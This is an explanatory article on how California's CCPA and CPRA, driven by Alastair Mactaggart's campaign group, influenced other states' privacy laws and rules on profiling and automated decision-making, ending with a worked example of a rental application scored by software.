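# The influence of Californians for Consumer Privacy's laws on state privacy and AI regulation in the United States

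## The campaign group and its two California laws

Californians for Consumer Privacy is a campaign group that seeks to give people stronger legal rights over the data companies hold about them. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, founded it with Celine Mactaggart and paid for nearly all of its campaigning. That campaigning led to two state laws, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) and the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), which voters passed as Proposition 24 in November 2020. The second law amended the first, so the name CCPA now covers both.

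The United States has no general federal law on personal data. The CCPA was the first comprehensive state privacy law, meaning one that applies across the economy rather than to a single industry such as banking. *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2025), a survey for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, counts eighteen more states that had passed one by 2024. All eighteen built on a bill from Washington State rather than on California's text. Some states have since regulated automated decisions and artificial intelligence. How much these laws owe to Mactaggart's group depends first on what its own two laws contain.

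### The 2018 bargain

Mactaggart's interest in privacy began at a cocktail party, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With Prop. 24, California is trying to rewrite the rules of online* (2020). A Google engineer there explained how companies track people's location, spending and political views and profit from the data through targeted advertising. Mactaggart decided to write a law. The first draft, in 2017, let companies collect and sell a person's data until that person objected (opt-out), because Mactaggart thought making companies ask first (opt-in) was too harsh. The draft was tougher on enforcement, with a private right of action that would have let anyone sue a company that violated their new rights.

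Californians can enact statutes without their legislature. A sponsor can put a proposed law on the ballot by gathering valid signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and a majority of voters can then pass it. *California's Proposition 24* (2020), an analysis by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), explains that under the state constitution the legislature may not amend a law that voters have passed unless that law permits it. This rule gives sponsors leverage over lawmakers even before anyone votes. Once a measure qualifies, lawmakers who dislike it can let it go to the polls and risk having to live with the sponsor's wording, or they can offer the sponsor an ordinary statute, which later legislatures are free to change, in return for withdrawing the measure. By accepting, the sponsor avoids the cost of a campaign and the risk of losing it.

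More than 629,000 people signed Mactaggart's petition. An opposing committee raised $2.15 million, and Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 24, Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)* lists Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft among the opponents. Lawmakers then offered to pass a privacy law if Mactaggart gave up the private right of action and left enforcement to the state's attorney general. He accepted. Both houses passed the bill unanimously, Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 28 June 2018, and the group withdrew its measure the same day. The bill was also milder than the initiative in other ways. It gave companies 30 days to fix a violation before any fine, and it let them vary their prices or service according to the data a person provided, which the initiative would have forbidden.

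The resulting law took effect in January 2020. It gave Californians the right to know what information a business had collected about them, to make the business delete it, and to stop the business selling it. Individuals could sue only over data breaches. Francis points out that the law lacked a right to correct inaccurate data, extra protection for sensitive data such as health records, and a duty on companies to assess the risks of what they do, all of which are normal in privacy laws elsewhere in the world. Francis suggests that the haste of the deal may explain these gaps.

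### Proposition 24

By early 2019 Mactaggart had concluded that the law had serious flaws. An exception for "service providers," added during the bill's passage, let the online advertising industry continue much as before, as long as every company that handled a person's data signed a contract describing its work as a service to the others. The opt-out covered selling data but did not clearly cover sharing it. According to a Consumer Reports analyst's comment in KQED's *Californians Say Yes to Expanding Nation's Toughest Data Privacy Law* (2020), Google, Facebook, Amazon and Spotify all maintained that the opt-out did not apply to their practices. Technology companies spent 2019 backing bills to narrow the law before it took effect, and Mactaggart thought the attorney general's office was too small to police the internet.

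Those bills were possible because the CCPA was an ordinary statute that the legislature could easily amend. Mactaggart had accepted this as part of the 2018 deal, but now he wanted to undo it. Bob Hertzberg, the state senator who had helped get the first initiative off the ballot, suggested a second one, according to the Benton Institute's *The Fight Over the Fight Over California's Privacy Future*, which summarises a report in *Wired*. This time the measure would go to a vote whatever the legislature offered. The first aim listed in Californians for Consumer Privacy's *Why CPRA* (2020) is to make it "almost impossible to weaken privacy in California", ahead of any new right for consumers.

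The campaign handed in 930,983 signatures in May 2020, about 50% more than the number of valid signatures it needed, and then had to sue the secretary of state to make counties finish checking a sample in time. Mactaggart supplied $6.50 million of the $6.55 million raised in support. Two opposing committees reported $34,440 between them, by Ballotpedia's figures, and the online advertising industry contributed nothing. The measure passed with 9,384,625 votes, or 56.2%. The result is weak evidence of what voters thought about any particular provision, because the text ran to 52 pages and, as Santa Clara University law professor Eric Goldman told KQED, many people voted yes mistakenly believing that they would otherwise have no privacy rights.

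The main changes to the CCPA were these:

| | As passed in 2018 | After the CPRA |
|---|---|---|
| Rights over one's data | Know, delete | Know, delete, correct |
| Opt-out | Sale of data | Sale, and sharing for advertising that follows people across sites |
| Sensitive data (health, race, religion, precise location and so on) | No special treatment | Right to limit its use |
| Size test based on volume of data | 50,000 consumers, households or devices | 100,000 consumers or households |
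| Risk assessments and security audits | None | Required of high-risk businesses, under rules still to come |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new agency |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | At the new agency's discretion |

The new agency, the California Privacy Protection Agency (now also called CalPrivacy), has a five-member board. The governor appoints two members, including the chair, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. The agency took over rulemaking from the attorney general and can fine a business up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional or involves a minor's data. Its guaranteed budget of $10 million a year was about twice what the attorney general had been spending on the CCPA, by EPIC's figures. No other state had a comparable agency. People from the campaign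 later took senior posts there. The agency's *About CalPrivacy* lists Mactaggart as a board member and Tom Kemp, a full-time volunteer on the 2020 campaign, as executive director.

Section 25 of the measure, in the text that the California Privacy Protection Agency publishes as *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020), lets a simple majority in each house amend the law, provided the changes "are consistent with and further the purpose and intent of this act". One stated purpose is that amendments should "not compromise or weaken consumer privacy", so the legislature can strengthen the law's privacy protections but not weaken them. Whether a given bill weakens them is open to some argument, because the same list of purposes requires attention to the effect on business and innovation. Accounts often overstate the limit on amendments; Ballotpedia, for example, describes the law as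 closed to amendment without a new vote of the people.

EPIC took no position on the measure but saw this floor as one of its main benefits. Goldman's blog post *Californians* urged a no vote mainly because the floor would take away most of the legislature's power to weigh privacy against other aims as circumstances changed. The two agree on how the floor works but disagree about whether the legislature or the industry's lobbyists posed the greater long-term danger. The bills of 2019 support EPIC's view, at least for the law's first years.

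Much of the opposition to Proposition 24 came from potential allies. Mary Ross, who had been president of the 2018 campaign, led the campaign against it. The American Civil Liberties Union's California affiliates and the Consumer Federation of California also opposed it. They mainly objected that Mactaggart, who could have put anything before the voters this time, had kept the opt-out default and had not restored the private right of action. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that neither supported nor opposed the measure, argued that most people never change their devices' default settings, so an opt-out law lets companies sell the data of many people who would rather they didn't. It also doubted that any agency would have the resources to pursue every violation.

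Mactaggart told the Los Angeles Times that he had given his word on lawsuits in the 2018 compromise, which excluded them, and felt bound by it even in a new initiative. This did not address EFF's point about resources. His answer to that was the new agency, plus the district and city attorneys, who he expected would also be able to bring cases. He gave a fuller defence of the opt-out default. He thought an opt-in rule might not survive in court, citing a 2011 Supreme Court decision against a Vermont law. He also considered a single "do not sell" signal, built into a browser or phone, better than deciding site by site, because it would let people opt out everywhere at once. EFF was not persuaded, because it read the measure as letting each business choose between obeying the signal and posting a "Do Not Sell" link. EPIC read the same provision more favourably, as allowing a business that honoured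 the signal to leave out the link.

The other dispute was over "pay for privacy". Opponents said the measure would let companies charge people for keeping their data to themselves, and objected especially to its exemption for loyalty schemes. Mactaggart answered that the 2018 law already allowed such schemes, and that any difference in price could not exceed the value of the data to the business. Consumer Reports, which supported the measure but disliked these schemes, agreed that it changed little about them and called it a missed opportunity. EPIC found the new wording looser, because a price difference now had to be "reasonably related" to the data's value rather than "directly related". The critics were therefore right that the CPRA weakened protections somewhat, but in 2018 the legislature had already allowed most of what they objected to.

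Mactaggart also wanted to influence privacy law outside California. After the vote, he told an industry conference that he did not expect Congress to act soon. AdExchanger's *Alastair Mactaggart, Architect Of The CCPA And CPRA*, which reported the talk, described it as more likely that other states would follow California. The CPRA modestly supports this wider aim by requiring the new agency to cooperate with privacy authorities in other states and countries so that protections apply consistently.

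### The clause on automated decisions

The official arguments for and against Proposition 24 in the state's voter guide did not mention automated decisions, but the CPRA addresses them in two places.

One provision defines profiling as "any form of automated processing of personal information" used "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", such as health, finances, reliability, behaviour and performance at work. The definition does not require anyone to make a decision based on the profile. It also leaves the agency to define the term further by regulation.

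The other is an item in a long list of subjects on which the agency must write rules. It requires regulations on "access and opt-out rights" for businesses' use of "automated decisionmaking technology", including profiling. When a person asks for access, the business will have to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely outcome for that person. Voters approved the item as section 1798.185(a)(16) of the Civil Code, and it is now (a)(15). The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, a set of replies to public comments, cites (a)(15) as the authority for treating profiling as part of automated decision-making technology.

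This clause instructs a regulator and does not itself give consumers a right. The rights to delete, to correct and to opt out of sale each have their own section of the statute, which a consumer can invoke against a company, but automated decisions have no such section. Until the agency acted, a Californian denied an apartment because of a scoring program had no right under the CCPA to refuse the program's use or demand an explanation of its decision. EPIC expected the clause to lead to the first right in the United States to opt out of automated decision-making, but described the clause itself as authority to issue regulations.

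The instruction also left the hardest choices to the agency. It does not define automated decision-making technology or specify whether a decision still counts as automated when a person reviews the result. It also sets no minimum importance for the decisions it covers, so as written it could apply to a film recommendation as well as a refused mortgage. A neighbouring item orders rules on risk assessments, with the stated goal of "restricting or prohibiting the processing" where the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. All these rules were due by 1 July 2022, but the agency missed the deadline by more than three years. The final package, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025) describes, dates from 2025, and its provisions on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027.

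The CPRA takes some of this wording from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The GDPR has an almost identical definition of profiling and the same phrase about the logic involved. Its Article 22 gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. American legislators later drew on both the word "solely" and the test of significant effects, but the CPRA's drafters put neither into their instruction to the agency.

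## What other states copied from California and what they refused

A law can influence legislators in other states in four ways. It can prompt them to act, give them a complete text to adopt, provide single provisions to fit into a text from somewhere else, or show them what to avoid. The CCPA's influence differs considerably across these four, so a claim that the rest of the country followed California, or refused to, may be right about one kind of influence and wrong about another.

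### The bills of 2019

The main evidence that California prompted other states to legislate comes from Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran (2021). *Catalyzing Privacy Law* examines whether American legislators were responding to the CCPA or to the GDPR, which commentators usually credited. The timing of the bills could not show which law had prompted them, because the GDPR took effect in May 2018 and California passed the CCPA a month later. The three law professors counted at least seventeen other states that considered or enacted a comprehensive privacy law in 2018 and 2019, and checked a selection of the bills for wording from either law.

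Most of the wording in other states' bills came from California. A Connecticut bill of January 2019 reproduced the CCPA with minor edits, including the toll-free telephone number for requests and the link titled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". A Massachusetts bill's core definition of personal information differed from California's by one word, but the bill added the right to sue that Mactaggart had traded away. Chander and colleagues classed proposals in at least seven further states as largely clones of the CCPA. They found very few bills, one of them in Washington State, with the internal compliance duties that the GDPR places on companies.

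They gave several reasons why states copied California. California already had a reputation in privacy law, and all fifty states now have a counterpart to its 2003 law on notifying people of data breaches. Many large companies would have to comply with the CCPA anyway, so similar duties elsewhere would cost them little. Legislators could also adapt a twenty-page American statute more easily than a European regulation with 99 articles and 173 recitals.

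This is good evidence of where drafters found their wording, but weaker evidence of why they wanted a law. In North Dakota, for example, Representative Jim Kasper decided to introduce a bill after watching a *60 Minutes* programme about the GDPR, though the bill took its main definitions from California. Another possible cause is the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, in which a consultancy misused tens of millions of people's data. California's legislature cited the scandal in the CCPA, but it could have prompted legislators elsewhere to act without any influence from California. The best argument for the professors' view is that the EU had had a broad data protection law since 1995, yet for more than twenty years no American state passed one like it, and the bills came only after there was an American example.

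Almost none of these bills became law. Connecticut and Hawaii replaced theirs with task forces, and North Dakota ordered a study. Nevada passed a law giving people the right to stop websites from selling their data, but it used its own wording and gave no right to see or delete the data. The professors still expected privacy law to keep spreading, with the CCPA as "the new minimum threshold for protection". Shortly before their article came out, Virginia became the second state with a comprehensive privacy law, which its legislators had based on a text other than the CCPA.

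### The Washington model

Virginia's text came from the Washington Privacy Act, which the professors had noted as an exception. State senator Reuven Carlyle introduced the bill in 2019, and lawmakers brought back versions of it in several later sessions. It never passed, largely because they could not agree on whether individuals should be able to sue. Francis counts about 108 million people living under the eighteen state laws built on it, compared with 39 million under the CCPA. No other state had adopted the CCPA as a complete text by the end of 2025.

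The Washington model takes much of its vocabulary from the GDPR. A "controller" decides why and how to process personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. The law usually applies to controllers that handle the data of at least a set number of the state's residents, often 100,000. The number is lower for controllers that earn at least a set share of their revenue from selling data. Residents can see, correct and delete their data and take a copy elsewhere. They can also opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of some profiling.

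Francis considers many of the resemblances to EU law superficial, because the model lacks the GDPR's basic rule that a company needs a legal ground before it processes anyone's data. Even so, the laws that states later passed contain more European language than the 2019 bills did. The finding that California had more influence than Europe therefore holds for the proposals that Chander and colleagues read, but not for the wording of the laws now in force.

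Minnesota considered both the California and Washington models, and the law it eventually passed follows Washington's. According to Robins Kaplan's *Prepare for Minn. Privacy Law to Catch Up to Calif., Wash*, a law firm article, Washington-style bills had failed there two years in a row before the first privacy bill of the 2021 session took California's approach. A new Washington-style bill followed within weeks.

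### Virginia's refusals and Connecticut's borrowings

Virginia, the first state to adopt the Washington model, defined a sale of personal data more narrowly in its 2021 law than California does. Virginia's definition covers only exchanges "for monetary consideration", while California's also covers "other valuable consideration". The difference matters because companies often trade data for services. Suppose a shop lets an analytics firm keep its customers' data, for the firm's own use, in return for free reports. That is probably a sale under California's law, so the customers can stop it, but it is not a sale under Virginia's. The difference is smaller for advertising because Virginians have a separate right to opt out of targeted advertisements.

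Virginia also left enforcement to its attorney general, created no agency, and excluded data about people as employees or business contacts, which the CCPA covers. Although its law is weaker than the CCPA in most respects, it went further on sensitive data. A company must get a Virginian's consent before it processes data such as health information or precise location, whereas a Californian has to tell the business to limit its use. If the Electronic Frontier Foundation was right that most people never change a default setting, this difference may protect the average person more than a broad definition of sale does.

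Colorado in 2021 and Connecticut in 2022 adopted Virginia's structure but restored some of the California provisions that Virginia had left out. Both states defined the sale of data to include exchanges for "other valuable consideration" and required companies to recognise the browser opt-out signals that Mactaggart had championed.

| | California | Virginia (as passed) | Colorado | Connecticut |
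|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a sale | Exchange for money or other valuable consideration | Exchange for money | Exchange for money or other valuable consideration | Exchange for money or other valuable consideration |
| Browser opt-out signals | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive data | Right to limit use | Consent | Consent | Consent |
| Data about employees | Covered | Generally excluded | Generally excluded | Generally excluded |
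| Specialist privacy agency | Yes | No | No | No |
| Broad power to write rules | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Smaller details also spread to other states. Most states that protect precise location define it as information that places a person within a radius of 1,750 feet. California and Colorado both use 1,850 feet, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because the number is so arbitrary.

Connecticut offers the best evidence that a state deliberately chose what to copy from California. When its legislators abandoned a bill copied from the CCPA in 2019, they told a new task force to study the California law and "consider what provisions could be implemented in this state". Three years later, Connecticut had a law that followed Washington State's structure and included several provisions from California. Virginia's motives are less clear. Its law differs from California's on many points, but the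 differences alone don't show that legislators saw California as a warning. They may have just preferred another bill that was ready to use.

The feature other states have refused longest is California's dedicated enforcement agency. *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026) still lists California as the state with a designated agency to enforce its law, while attorneys general enforce most of the others. Much of what Mactaggart added in 2020 relied on that agency, which may be one reason other states could not easily adopt his text.

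### An unstable text or a successful lobby

Francis suggests that the CCPA changed too often to serve as a template, and the dates give this some support. A state that copied the law in January 2019 would have copied a text that California's legislature amended later that year. The attorney general added detailed regulations in 2020, and voters passed Proposition 24 that November, with most of it due to take effect in 2023. A state could have copied the clauses on risk assessments and automated decisions, but they would have done very little without a regulator to write the rules. Francis finds that only Colorado and New Jersey, among the states that followed the Washington model, explicitly granted broad power to write rules.

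This explanation works better for the years after Proposition 24 than for 2019. The CCPA's complexity didn't deter the sponsors of the 2019 bills, and most of those bills had failed before Mactaggart's second initiative reached the ballot. The Washington bill was also unsettled, because its sponsors revised it from one session to the next, and no state had enacted a version of it before Virginia did. But it was simpler, and legislators could take the latest version without waiting for regulations.

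The other explanation is lobbying. Francis mentions it only in a footnote, as a possible contributing factor, and cites two *Politico* articles on coordinated efforts to promote the Washington model. The first, "Tech Lobbyists Are Running the Table on State Privacy Laws", is from 2023. The second, from 2024, is about Andrew Kingman, "the man quietly rewriting American privacy law".

The model's contents suited the companies that had tried to narrow the CCPA. Virginia's version gave consumers no right to sue, created no new regulator and left most trades of data for services out of its definition of sale. Companies also gain when states use the same text, whatever it contains. *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026) describes one technology trade association's complaint that varying definitions and consent rules raise costs for businesses that operate nationwide.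 The association prefers a single national framework, but a common template for the states achieves some of the same uniformity.

Lobbying cannot fully explain these laws, because legislators kept adding provisions that companies had little reason to want. The model already required consent for sensitive data when it began to spread, and Colorado and Connecticut soon made it stricter. By September 2026, more than half of the states with comprehensive laws had amended them. EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) describes a trend of states strengthening their existing laws, and warns that the SECURE Data Act, a bill in Congress, would override such laws and end the trend.

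The two explanations are compatible, because a legislator who found California's text too unsettled needed another one, and lobbyists were promoting one. The evidence on lobbying shows the lobbyists' aims more clearly than their effect in any particular state, and the evidence for the instability explanation rests mostly on timing. Testimony from bill sponsors about who gave them their drafts would distinguish the two explanations better than comparing the texts further.

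### The laws of 2026

No state passed a new comprehensive privacy law in 2025. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont each passed one in 2026, bringing the total to twenty-three by Jones's count. The law firm Wiley's alert *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026) says the Oklahoma and Louisiana laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and Alabama's on 1 May 2027.

Louisiana's law follows the Washington model in nearly everything. It has controllers and processors, consent for sensitive data, an exclusion for employees, and enforcement by the attorney general. The exception is the test for which businesses it covers, and there the Louisiana Legislature's *Louisiana Data Privacy Act* (2026) closely follows California. A business need meet only one of the three thresholds:

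| | CCPA as passed in 2018 | CCPA as amended by the CPRA | Louisiana, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | Over $25 million | Over $25 million, adjusted for inflation | Over $25 million |
| Volume of data | Buys, receives, sells or shares data of 50,000 consumers, households or devices | Buys, sells or shares data of 100,000 consumers or households | Buys, receives, sells or shares data of 75,000 consumers, households or devices |
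| Income from data | At least 50% of revenue from selling it | At least 50% from selling or sharing it | At least 50% of revenue from selling it |

Except for the figure of 75,000, the wording of Louisiana's thresholds matches the law California passed in 2018. California has since replaced that wording. Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Becomes You, Bayou State* recognises the thresholds as Californian but treats one phrase, "receives for the business's commercial purposes", as Louisiana's own addition. The phrase is missing from today's CCPA, but Chander and colleagues quote it from the 2018 text, and it was still in the California Legislature's *AB874* a year later. Louisiana considered a comprehensive bill in 2019, when copies of the CCPA were circulating widely, so the wording may have come from an old draft.

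The passage borrowed from California uses that state's term, "personal information", which the Louisiana law never defines, while the rest of the law uses "personal data". The part taken from the Washington model should make companies that hold de-identified data promise not to try to reidentify anyone, but it omits the "not". The drafters appear to have assembled the law from existing pieces. The California passage also extends the law to more businesses. Most Washington-model laws cover a business according to how many residents' data it handles. In Louisiana, as in California, revenue alone can be enough, so a large company that does business in the state can be covered even if it holds data on only a few thousand Louisianans.

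Some Californian provisions now reach new states through other states' laws. Louisiana's definition of sale includes "other valuable consideration", which Future of Privacy Forum lists among the features of the Connecticut version of the model, although California had it first. Louisiana also lets people use a global setting on a device to opt out of sale and targeted advertising, but a company may ignore the setting unless it already processes similar requests to comply with another state's law. The right's usefulness to Louisianans therefore depends partly on what California, Colorado and Connecticut require.

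Delaware's borrowing is more recent and came through an amendment. Governor Matt Meyer signed House Bill 380 on 2 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains, a company that discloses personal data to a third party will need a contract that does five things:

- limit the disclosure to specified purposes;
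- bind the recipient to the duties in Delaware's law;
- let the company take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient uses the data consistently with those duties;
- make the recipient give notice if it can no longer meet them;
- let the company stop and remedy any unauthorised use.

Delaware has now adopted five of the contract terms that the CPRA put into section 1798.100(d) of California's Civil Code, and it lists them in the same order. Both laws use the phrase "stop and remediate unauthorized use". Stricter contract terms were part of the CPRA's response to the "service provider" exception of 2018.

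Delaware's version applies to disclosures more generally, whereas California's duty covers third parties when a business sells data to them or shares it for advertising. Delaware also adds a requirement that the company investigate the recipient through questionnaires and a review of relevant documents, and take further measures when the data is more sensitive. Delaware House Democrats' *House Passes Griffith Bills to Improve Data Privacy for Delawareans* (2026) called this duty the first of its kind.

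The official synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) names Connecticut, New Jersey, Montana and Oregon as models for other parts of the amendment. It does not attribute the contract duties to any state or mention California.

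## The right to opt out of profiling and the test of human involvement

Virginia's 2021 law gave residents a right to opt out of some profiling, which the CPRA had left to a regulator's rules. The Code of Virginia's *Personal data rights; consumers* lets residents tell a company to stop using their data for "profiling in furtherance of decisions that produce legal or similarly significant effects". The Code's *Definitions* defines profiling much as the CPRA does, and says a decision has such effects if it results in the company providing or denying credit, housing, insurance, education, a job, health care, criminal justice or necessities such as food and water. The right does not cover a program that guesses which shoes a customer will like, although this is also profiling, because it does not lead to a decision of this kind.

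Colorado and Connecticut then adopted nearly the same right. The main difference was that Connecticut let people opt out only where the profiling contributed to a "solely automated" decision.

### European wording by way of Washington

Virginia's right to opt out of profiling does not appear to have come from California, judging by the texts of the two laws, even though Virginia enacted it four months after Californians passed the CPRA.

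| | GDPR, Article 22 | Washington bill of 2020 | CPRA, November 2020 | Virginia, March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person gets | Right not to be subject to the decision | Right to opt out of profiling | Access and opt-out rights, once an agency writes the rules | Right to opt out of profiling |
| Solely automated decisions only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Legal or similarly significant effects required | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
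| List of decisions covered | None in the article | Credit, housing, jobs, food and water, and others | None | Almost the same as Washington's |

The Washington bill attached the European test of significant effects to an opt-out and added the list of decisions. Virginia adopted both the test and the list, neither of which appears in the CPRA's clause. Virginia and California define profiling similarly, but both definitions come from the GDPR, so the similarity is not evidence that Virginia copied California. Virginia's definition omits performance at work, which the GDPR and the CPRA both include. The omission is consistent with Virginia's decision to leave employees out of its law.

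The dates alone would not have shown whether the Washington bill or Mactaggart's second initiative influenced the other. Francis cites a February 2020 comparison of the two by the Future of Privacy Forum, so both texts were public nine months before the vote, and each set of drafters could have read the other's work. California may also have contributed the form of the right, since the CCPA had made opting out the usual way for Americans to object to a use of their data. But federal law had let bank customers opt out of some data sharing since 1999, so legislators did not need California for that idea either.

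Virginia changed the European right in two ways. EU regulators read Article 22 as a general ban, with exceptions, that protects people even if they don't object, while Virginians have to opt out. But Virginia also left out the word "solely", so its right can apply to decisions that Article 22 does not cover.

### When a person reviews the result

Companies often have an employee look at a program's recommendation before acting on it, especially when the decision is a serious one. How much the opt-out is worth therefore depends on how the law treats that employee. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Automated Decisionmaking and Profiling (ADM) Requirements in U.S. State Privacy Laws* (2024), from a think tank that a law firm and its corporate members fund, treats this as one of the main divisions among the states. The nineteen comprehensive laws that states had passed by 2024 fall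 into five groups, going by their original wording except where a date appears:

| Profiling that a person can opt out of | States |
|---|---|
| None | Iowa, Utah |
| Only where the processing or decision is "solely" automated | Delaware, Indiana, Maryland, Montana, Nebraska, New Hampshire, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Texas; Connecticut until July 2026 |
| Where the decision is "automated" | Minnesota; Connecticut from July 2026 |
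| Where it contributes to a significant decision, with no stated limit on human involvement | Kentucky, New Jersey, Oregon, Virginia |
| Depends on the quality of human review, under regulations | Colorado; California from January 2027 |

Virginia's wording appears to cover decisions that a person makes with a program's help, because profiling can be "in furtherance of" a decision without being its only basis. According to a survey on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, the right "may" extend this far. Virginia has no regulations that would confirm this reading.

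Connecticut originally let consumers opt out of profiling only for solely automated decisions. If an employee had to approve each result, a company could argue that the decision was not solely automated and refuse the opt-out. The legislature closed most of this gap in 2025. Since 1 July 2026, the right has covered profiling in furtherance of "any automated decision" with a legal or similarly significant effect. A company can still argue that a human made the decision, but it can no longer refuse an opt-out just because a human was involved.

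Colorado dealt with the problem in more detail, through rules that its attorney general wrote and that took effect on 1 July 2023. While the office was preparing them, the Future of Privacy Forum (2022) urged it to put a "broad range" of profiling decisions under the opt-out. The final rules distinguish three levels of human engagement:

- In solely automated processing, no person reviews, oversees or intervenes in the processing. The company must honour an opt-out.
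- In human reviewed processing, a person looks at the result but does not give meaningful consideration to the output or the data behind it, or cannot influence the outcome. The company must honour an opt-out here too.
- In human involved processing, a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and has authority to change or influence the outcome. The company may refuse an opt-out.

In Colorado, a company may refuse a person's request to opt out of profiling if real human judgement is involved in the decision. It must tell the person that it has refused and explain, among other things, what decision the profiling is used for, which kinds of data it uses, the logic in plain language, and what part the human plays.

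An opt-out is of little use to someone who learns about the profiling only after a decision has gone against them. Minnesota's 2024 law was the first of these laws to add a right to contest the result. Minnesotans can question the outcome, learn the reason for it and review the data used. Where feasible, the company must also tell them what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do next time. If the data was wrong, they can have it corrected and the decision reconsidered. Connecticut's 2025 amendment contains a narrower right. It applies only where feasible, does not require advice on getting a better result, and allows reconsideration on corrected data only for housing decisions. Neither state took the right from California's law, which had no equivalent.

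### California's rules for 2027

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) establish the rights that the CPRA required in 2020. They apply only to businesses that meet at least one of the CCPA's three thresholds. In *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) expects the revenue threshold to be about $28 million in 2027.

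The next question is whether the business uses ADMT, which the rules define as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it. A program substantially replaces human decision-making if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision.

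California's test requires more of the reviewer than Colorado's. A Colorado reviewer can meet the standard by seriously considering the output alone, and Colorado's definition does not mention training. Both tests resemble EU regulators' guidance on Article 22, which calls for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Colorado's rules had been in force for two years when California finished its own, so Colorado cannot have taken its test from the final California text.

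However, a business gains more from passing California's test, because its program then falls outside the definition of ADMT and the business owes the person no notice, explanation or opt-out under these rules. A National Law Review article presents sufficient human involvement as a way for organisations to avoid the compliance work altogether.

If the program does count as ADMT, the rules apply when the business uses it for a significant decision, meaning one that results in the provision or denial of:

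- financial or lending services;
- housing;
- education, including admission, qualifications, suspension and expulsion;
- work, including hiring, pay, the assignment of tasks, promotion and dismissal;
- health care.

This list expressly excludes advertising and is shorter than Virginia's, which also includes insurance, criminal justice and basic necessities. But this list covers work in much more detail and includes independent contractors.

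Before using ADMT for such a decision, the business must give notice, no later than when it collects the data it plans to process. If it already holds the data for another purpose, it must give notice before the new use. The notice must state the specific decision, the kinds of data that affect the output, how the business uses that output, and how it would decide about someone who opts out. Saying only that the business uses ADMT "to make a significant decision" is too vague.

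Afterwards, a person can ask how the program reached its output about them and how the business used it. The answer has to be specific enough for them to understand how the program processed their information, and it may include the parameters and the output. In both the notice and the answer, the business can withhold trade secrets and details that would help people commit fraud or breach its security.

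Of the three rights, the right to opt out is subject to the most conditions. If a person opts out before processing begins, the business must not start. If they opt out later, it must stop within 15 business days and tell its contractors to do the same. But a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. That reviewer must understand the program's output and consider whatever the person submits. Californians are therefore entitled to either an opt-out or an appeal, but the business chooses which.

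Two further exceptions concern work and education, and neither requires the business to offer an appeal. One covers hiring and admission, if the business uses ADMT only to assess how well someone would perform the job or course. The other covers assigning work and setting pay, if the business uses ADMT only for those purposes. Under both exceptions, the ADMT must work for its purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate. Neither exception covers promotion or dismissal, so an employer that uses ADMT to choose whom to dismiss must offer either an opt-out or an appeal.

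### A rental application in four states

Suppose a large landlord's software scores everyone who applies for an apartment. One applicant gets a low score, and a clerk confirms the refusal thirty seconds after seeing the score, without opening the application.

The four privacy laws cover only some landlords. The landlord in this example is an ordinary for-profit company that handles the data of more than 100,000 residents of each state. That figure matters most in Virginia and Colorado, where a landlord with a few thousand apartments could fall below it. In California, such a landlord's revenue alone might bring it under the law.

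The source of the data also affects whether these laws apply. The Code of Virginia's *Scope; exemptions* excludes information about a person's credit or character to the extent that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates its use, and the other three states have similar exemptions. A landlord who uses a report from a tenant-screening agency may therefore have no duties to the applicant under these laws for that use. Federal law would require the landlord to tell the applicant that the report had contributed to the refusal, but would not let the applicant opt out of the scoring. This example is therefore also limited to a landlord whose software uses only the application form and the company's own records of past tenants.

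In Virginia the applicant can opt out, because the software predicts reliability and the landlord denies housing as a result. The statute makes no exception for decisions that involve a clerk. But the landlord has 45 days to respond to a request and can extend that by another 45, by which time someone else may be living in the apartment. The statute also gives the applicant no right to have the denial of housing reconsidered. It allows an appeal only when a company fails to act on a privacy request.

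Before July 2026, the clerk's click might have prevented the applicant from opting out in Connecticut. The applicant can now opt out unless the landlord can show that the decision was not automated, which would be hard on these facts. The right to contest the decision is probably more useful. If the software had confused the applicant with a former tenant who left owing rent, the applicant could, where feasible, have the record corrected and the application scored again.

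Colorado's rules would probably classify the clerk's work as human reviewed processing, so the landlord would have to honour an opt-out. A clerk who only confirms what is on the screen has considered very little. The thirty seconds spent would not settle the question alone, because a short look at a simple score could in principle be meaningful. If the clerk had read the application, weighed it against the score and been free to approve it, the landlord could have refused the opt-out but would still have had to explain the profiling.

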